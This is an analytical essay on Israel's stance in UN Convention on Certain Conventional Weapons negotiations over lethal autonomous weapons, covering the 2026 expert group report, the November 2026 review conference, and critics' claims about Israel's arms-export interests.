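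Israel's concern about law enforcement is fair, but the word "lethal" is a poor way to address it, because police can use lethal weapons and soldiers can use non-lethal ones. Limiting the rules to armed conflict would exclude policing more directly. The CCW also already covers some weapons that aren't meant to kill, since its fourth protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

The argument that deleting "lethal" would delay the talks has more support, because delegates struggled to agree even with the word included. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 delegates were still debating whether to add "with lethal force" to the description of the weapons. Israel welcomed the addition. Belgium's delegate feared that it would exclude less-than-lethal and cyber weapons, and Denmark's said that IHL has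 no criterion of lethality. Norway, Canada and Belgium could accept "with force" instead. But keeping the word also took time, so it is unclear whether deleting it would have slowed the talks more.

Japan's delegate thought the disputed phrase would do little harm, because another subparagraph made clear that weapons remained covered even when their use killed nobody. Later that week the chair recorded a similar understanding. According to the United Nations transcript, the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed to do. On that reading, Harpy's makers could not exclude it from the description by saying they built it to destroy radars.

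The chair also said that a weapon is still covered if people choose a class of targets and the system selects targets within that class, which is how Harpy works. In 2025, Israel had asked for the description to cover only systems that *independently* identify and select targets, in order to exclude homing missiles that people launch at a specific target. The chair's reading excludes those missiles but still covers Harpy.

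### Why Israel abstained on the paragraph about international law

Israel says that international humanitarian law (IHL) fully applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems, yet in November 2023 it abstained on the preambular paragraph affirming that international law applies to these weapons. The First Committee kept the paragraph by 148 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. The paragraph refers to "autonomous weapons systems", without the word "lethal", and includes the UN Charter and human rights law alongside IHL.

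Israel did not explain its vote on this paragraph, so its reason can only be inferred. The most likely reason is that the paragraph omits the word "lethal", which Israel insisted on in its statement that day. China and Türkiye, which also abstained on the paragraph, and India, which cast the only vote against it, raised similar objections to the resolution's terminology. But terminology cannot explain all of Israel's abstentions, because Israel also abstained on two operative paragraphs that included the word. Since it abstained on every paragraph put to a separate vote, it may have had no particular objection to this one.

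Israel may also have objected to the resolution's reference to human rights law. Human rights law generally sets a stricter test for killing than IHL, which allows attacks on enemy fighters even when they pose no immediate threat. Russia and Iran both objected to how the resolution treated human rights, but Israel did not mention human rights in its explanation. Better evidence came in September 2026, when Israel asked the GGE to delete the words "international law, in particular" before a reference to IHL. Its delegate said the broader phrase risked "importing obligations from other legal regimes".

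That makes an objection to human rights law in 2023 more plausible, but the evidence comes from later, and Israel has not been consistent about the phrase. Israel used it in its own 2024 submission, saying that "existing international law, and in particular, international humanitarian law" fully applies to LAWS. It may have been willing to accept the phrase in a general statement but not in a rule about how armies may use weapons. In 2026 Israel was also open to an American alternative that referred to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway's delegate thought this wording would still cover human rights law where it applies in war.

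## Whether a binding treaty is premature

Calling a treaty premature implies that states could reasonably negotiate one later. A government that considers existing law sufficient has no need to argue about timing, because it would consider a treaty just as unnecessary in ten years. Press reports from November 2026 attribute an argument about timing to Israel, but Israel's own statements are less clear.

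### What Israel has said about timing

In its 2023 explanation of vote, Israel asked for a "prudent and measured" approach. In its 2024 submission, it wrote that "our understanding and expectations" of the technology could shift, so a "serious and responsible discussion" required care. Israel did not use the word "premature" in either document. In both, it described how states should discuss these weapons but did not say what conditions, if any, would lead it to negotiate a treaty.

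Israel came closer to addressing the question on 8 September 2026, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) were preparing for November's review conference, which sets the convention's work for the next five years. Many speakers that morning argued over whether the next mandate should be to negotiate or only to keep talking. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Israel's delegate said that the outcome of the expert group's work "does not prejudge the nature" of its recommendations and that Israel was ready to "continue the constructive discussion in future mandates". The statement left open the possibility of a treaty, but Israel did not offer to negotiate one.

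The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) that Russia, the United States, Israel and other states considered the demands for a new protocol premature and excessive. The word "premature" comes from the newspaper's summary of several governments' positions, not from a quotation of an Israeli delegate.

### What governments are waiting for

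Governments that consider a treaty premature disagree about what should happen first. In 2023 the United States and Australia wanted states to first clarify how international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to autonomous weapons. That March, they had proposed draft articles for this purpose with Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

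China wanted agreement on definitions and other basics first, though it had otherwise supported a treaty for years. In 2019, according to Stop Killer Robots, it called a binding instrument on fully autonomous weapons "necessary". Israel gives a different reason for caution, saying that the technology and states' understanding of it are still changing.

States can meet the American and Chinese conditions by finishing a diplomatic task. They would find it much harder to know when they had met Israel's condition, because nobody can say when a technology has stopped changing.

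### What states agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted its final report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

The report contains a "working characterization" of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a description of what the term covers. India's delegate said states had agreed on one for the first time, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). The American delegate said agreement on this point had "long eluded us" and called the result flexible and clear.

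The working characterisation falls short of a treaty definition, and the chair had to add an interpretive statement to it. But negotiators can settle the final wording, and Italy's delegate thought the description was broad enough for them to refine. So the lack of a definition is no longer a good reason to refuse to start negotiations. It may never have been China's main reason. China's delegate welcomed the report and supported new rules, but asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" rather than treaty negotiations. China may also have thought that some of its other conditions were still unmet.

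The group made less progress on clarifying the law. The table summarises delegates' accounts of the report at the preparatory meeting.

| Subject | What states agreed | What they dropped or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Compliance with the law requires control and human judgement, direct or indirect | Human authorisation of material changes to a system's mission or targets |
| Predictability | People must be able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects | Explicit references to reliability, predictability and traceability |
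| Prohibitions | General rules of existing IHL | Specific bans on systems that target people or have unpredictable effects |
| Legal review | IHL applies fully to these weapons | Whether and when to review a system again after modifying it |
| Accountability | People cannot transfer responsibility to a machine | How to apply this in practice |

The American delegate said the group "simply needs more time" on how existing rules apply and on reviews of modified systems. France's delegate listed similar gaps but was willing to start negotiating. Norway and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that negotiators could fill the gaps, and Human Rights Watch (2026) told the GGE that the remaining changes "can wait for negotiations". Norway pointed out that CCW members had combined negotiations with expert meetings in the early 2000s, when they worked on explosive remnants of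 war.

That answer is good where the open issues are technical, but less convincing where governments disagree about whether a rule should exist at all, because a negotiation that works by consensus would face the same deadlock. Austria's delegate said that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve any of the outstanding issues either.

Austria also complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. If so, some of the gaps that now make a treaty look premature exist because governments objected to filling them. Israel, for example, had warned that week against requiring a person to authorise modifications, and the final report contains no such requirement. Norway described that proposal more neutrally, saying it had not matured in time. The delegates' accounts do not show whose objection was decisive.

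Israel would find it difficult to adopt the American argument in full. It wants states to discuss how existing law applies, but it has already concluded that this law is sufficient, so it has given no reason why it would want a treaty after those discussions.

### Changing technology and absent military powers

Other states share Israel's concern about the pace of change. India's delegate said in September 2026 that rules should be able to keep up with the technology, and asked for enough time to continue deliberating. The American delegate wanted the group to stay current with the technology and states' practice.

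This is a strong argument against detailed technical rules, such as a fixed testing method for a particular kind of software. It is weaker against limits on what a weapon may target, where it may operate and for how long, since those limits can stay the same when the software changes. The chair of the GGE said the group had tried to write a characterisation that would "withstand the test of time". States can also revise rules that become outdated, as CCW members did with their protocol on landmines. Sri Lanka's delegate proposed yearly checks on the convention's progress until 2031 and mechanisms to monitor new military uses of AI.

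Singapore's delegate used "premature" in another sense. Singapore also hopes for binding rules, but its delegate said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and using these weapons stayed out. On this view, a treaty is premature until the main military powers are willing to join.

The concern is realistic, but if a treaty is premature until its opponents are willing to join, they can delay it for as long as they like, however much the experts settle. Waiting may not change their minds. Russia's delegate told the same meeting that there were no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions or prohibitions. Singapore's point is a better reason to write a treaty that these states might accept than to postpone writing one.

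### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

In 1995, CCW members adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before armies had used such weapons widely and while laser technology was still developing. The precedent is relevant because they acted under the same convention and by consensus. Under its mandate, the GGE also had to take into account "the example of existing Protocols", according to the United Nations.

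But the laser ban covers only weapons built to blind people. Armies can still use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distances and marking targets, so governments could accept the ban without giving up much. Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, and The Jerusalem Post lists drones, ground vehicles, air defences and naval vessels among them. Some governments also value it highly. Russia's delegate said in 2023 that autonomous weapons play an important role in defence and in countering terrorists and mines.

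The two cases also differ in how easily states could identify the weapon. The laser protocol depends on what a weapon's designers meant it to do, whereas the GGE's chair said the test for LAWS is what a system can do. A system's capabilities may change with a software update.

The comparison with blinding lasers therefore supports an early ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons better than it supports a treaty regulating all of them. The ICRC's proposed ban on systems that target people is the closest equivalent to the laser ban, though armies would probably give up more by accepting it.

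### Rules for weapons already in use

States may already have missed the chance to act as early as they did in 1995. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) called autonomous weapons "already a reality" and said they were spreading fast. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cited Ukraine as an example of where armies were deploying them, but maintained that states still had time. Activists believed that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November.

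Supporters of a treaty argue that rules will be harder to agree on once such weapons are common. This is plausible, because an army that has bought a weapon, trained with it and planned around it loses more by giving it up, and each army can point to its rivals' weapons as a reason to keep its own. If states wait for the technology to mature before negotiating, their armies may already have the weapons by then.

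States banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after armies had used both for decades, and the visible harm to civilians helped to build support for the bans. Experience with a weapon can thus make a treaty easier to argue for, but civilians are harmed in the meantime. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction at the review conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The United States, Russia and Israel stayed out of both the mine and cluster munition treaties, so neither treaty shows that adopting rules late persuades the states with the most to lose.

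### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. WILPF, the parent organisation of Reaching Critical Will, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week of talks in March. In September, Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African members of the CCW. Ireland's delegate said the two statements together represented a majority of the convention's members.

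Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. They wanted CCW members to adopt a protocol within a year, according to Kommersant. The conference took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but "big arms-producing nations like the US, Russia and Israel" opposed this, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the result gave countries two years to suggest regulations, which might be binding or optional.

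The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, an earlier version of the Reuters story, also carried a misleading headline that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the talks. According to the story, they opposed binding rules on a short timetable. Because the conference decided by consensus, all three must have let the two-year mandate pass.

Reuters attributed most of the obstruction to Russia, whose objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Neither version of the story quotes an Israeli delegate or describes a change Israel sought. The reports are good evidence that Israel opposed the seven states' plan, but they do not show whether it objected to the timetable or to any binding treaty.

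The result is close to what Israel had asked for in September, since the talks continue in the CCW and the legal form of any outcome remains open. But members now have a deadline for producing rules, which suits Israel less than another open-ended discussion would. One diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had "managed to impose many obstacles" to a protocol, but that one was still possible. Another, from a country that favours new law, called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

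### Whether Israel is protecting its own weapons

Critics say Israel is cautious because it builds and uses the weapons a treaty might restrict. The Palestinian delegate told CCW members in September 2026 that such technologies are developed and tested by states on populations including the Palestinians "before being marketed internationally as battle-tested". Israel does have a commercial interest to protect, since its state-owned arms industry sells the Harpy.

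A treaty could affect Israel's arms exports even if Israel never joined it, because countries that did join might have to stop buying some Israeli weapons or accept limits on their use. How much Israel would lose depends on whether the treaty banned weapons like Harpy or only restricted them.

However, an interest in selling weapons does not reliably predict a government's position. France is also a major arms exporter, and its delegate said in September that the GGE's next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument. Israel's record fits the critics' explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that existing law is enough, and a government may have both motives. Israel's motive does not show whether its legal arguments are right.

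Israel did not answer the charge directly in its 2024 submission. It came closest when it said that these weapons "may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations". Israel acknowledges their military value but presents it as compatible with protecting civilians.

Critics also cite the war in Gaza. In its October 2024 statement, *79th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, the campaign Stop Killer Robots said that reports of Israel's military AI tools there showed an erosion of human control, and used them to argue for immediate negotiations. These reports are weak evidence that Israel is protecting autonomous weapons. An AI targeting aid analyses data and suggests people or places to attack, but a person still decides whether to strike, which is not the case with an autonomous weapon.

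By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was also drawing this distinction, listing Gaza under "military AI more broadly" and Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons in use. The Gaza reports are more relevant to what human control should mean. An officer who approves a machine's suggestions without properly checking them may add little protection for civilians. But a treaty limited to weapons that attack without further human action would not cover that officer's targeting software.
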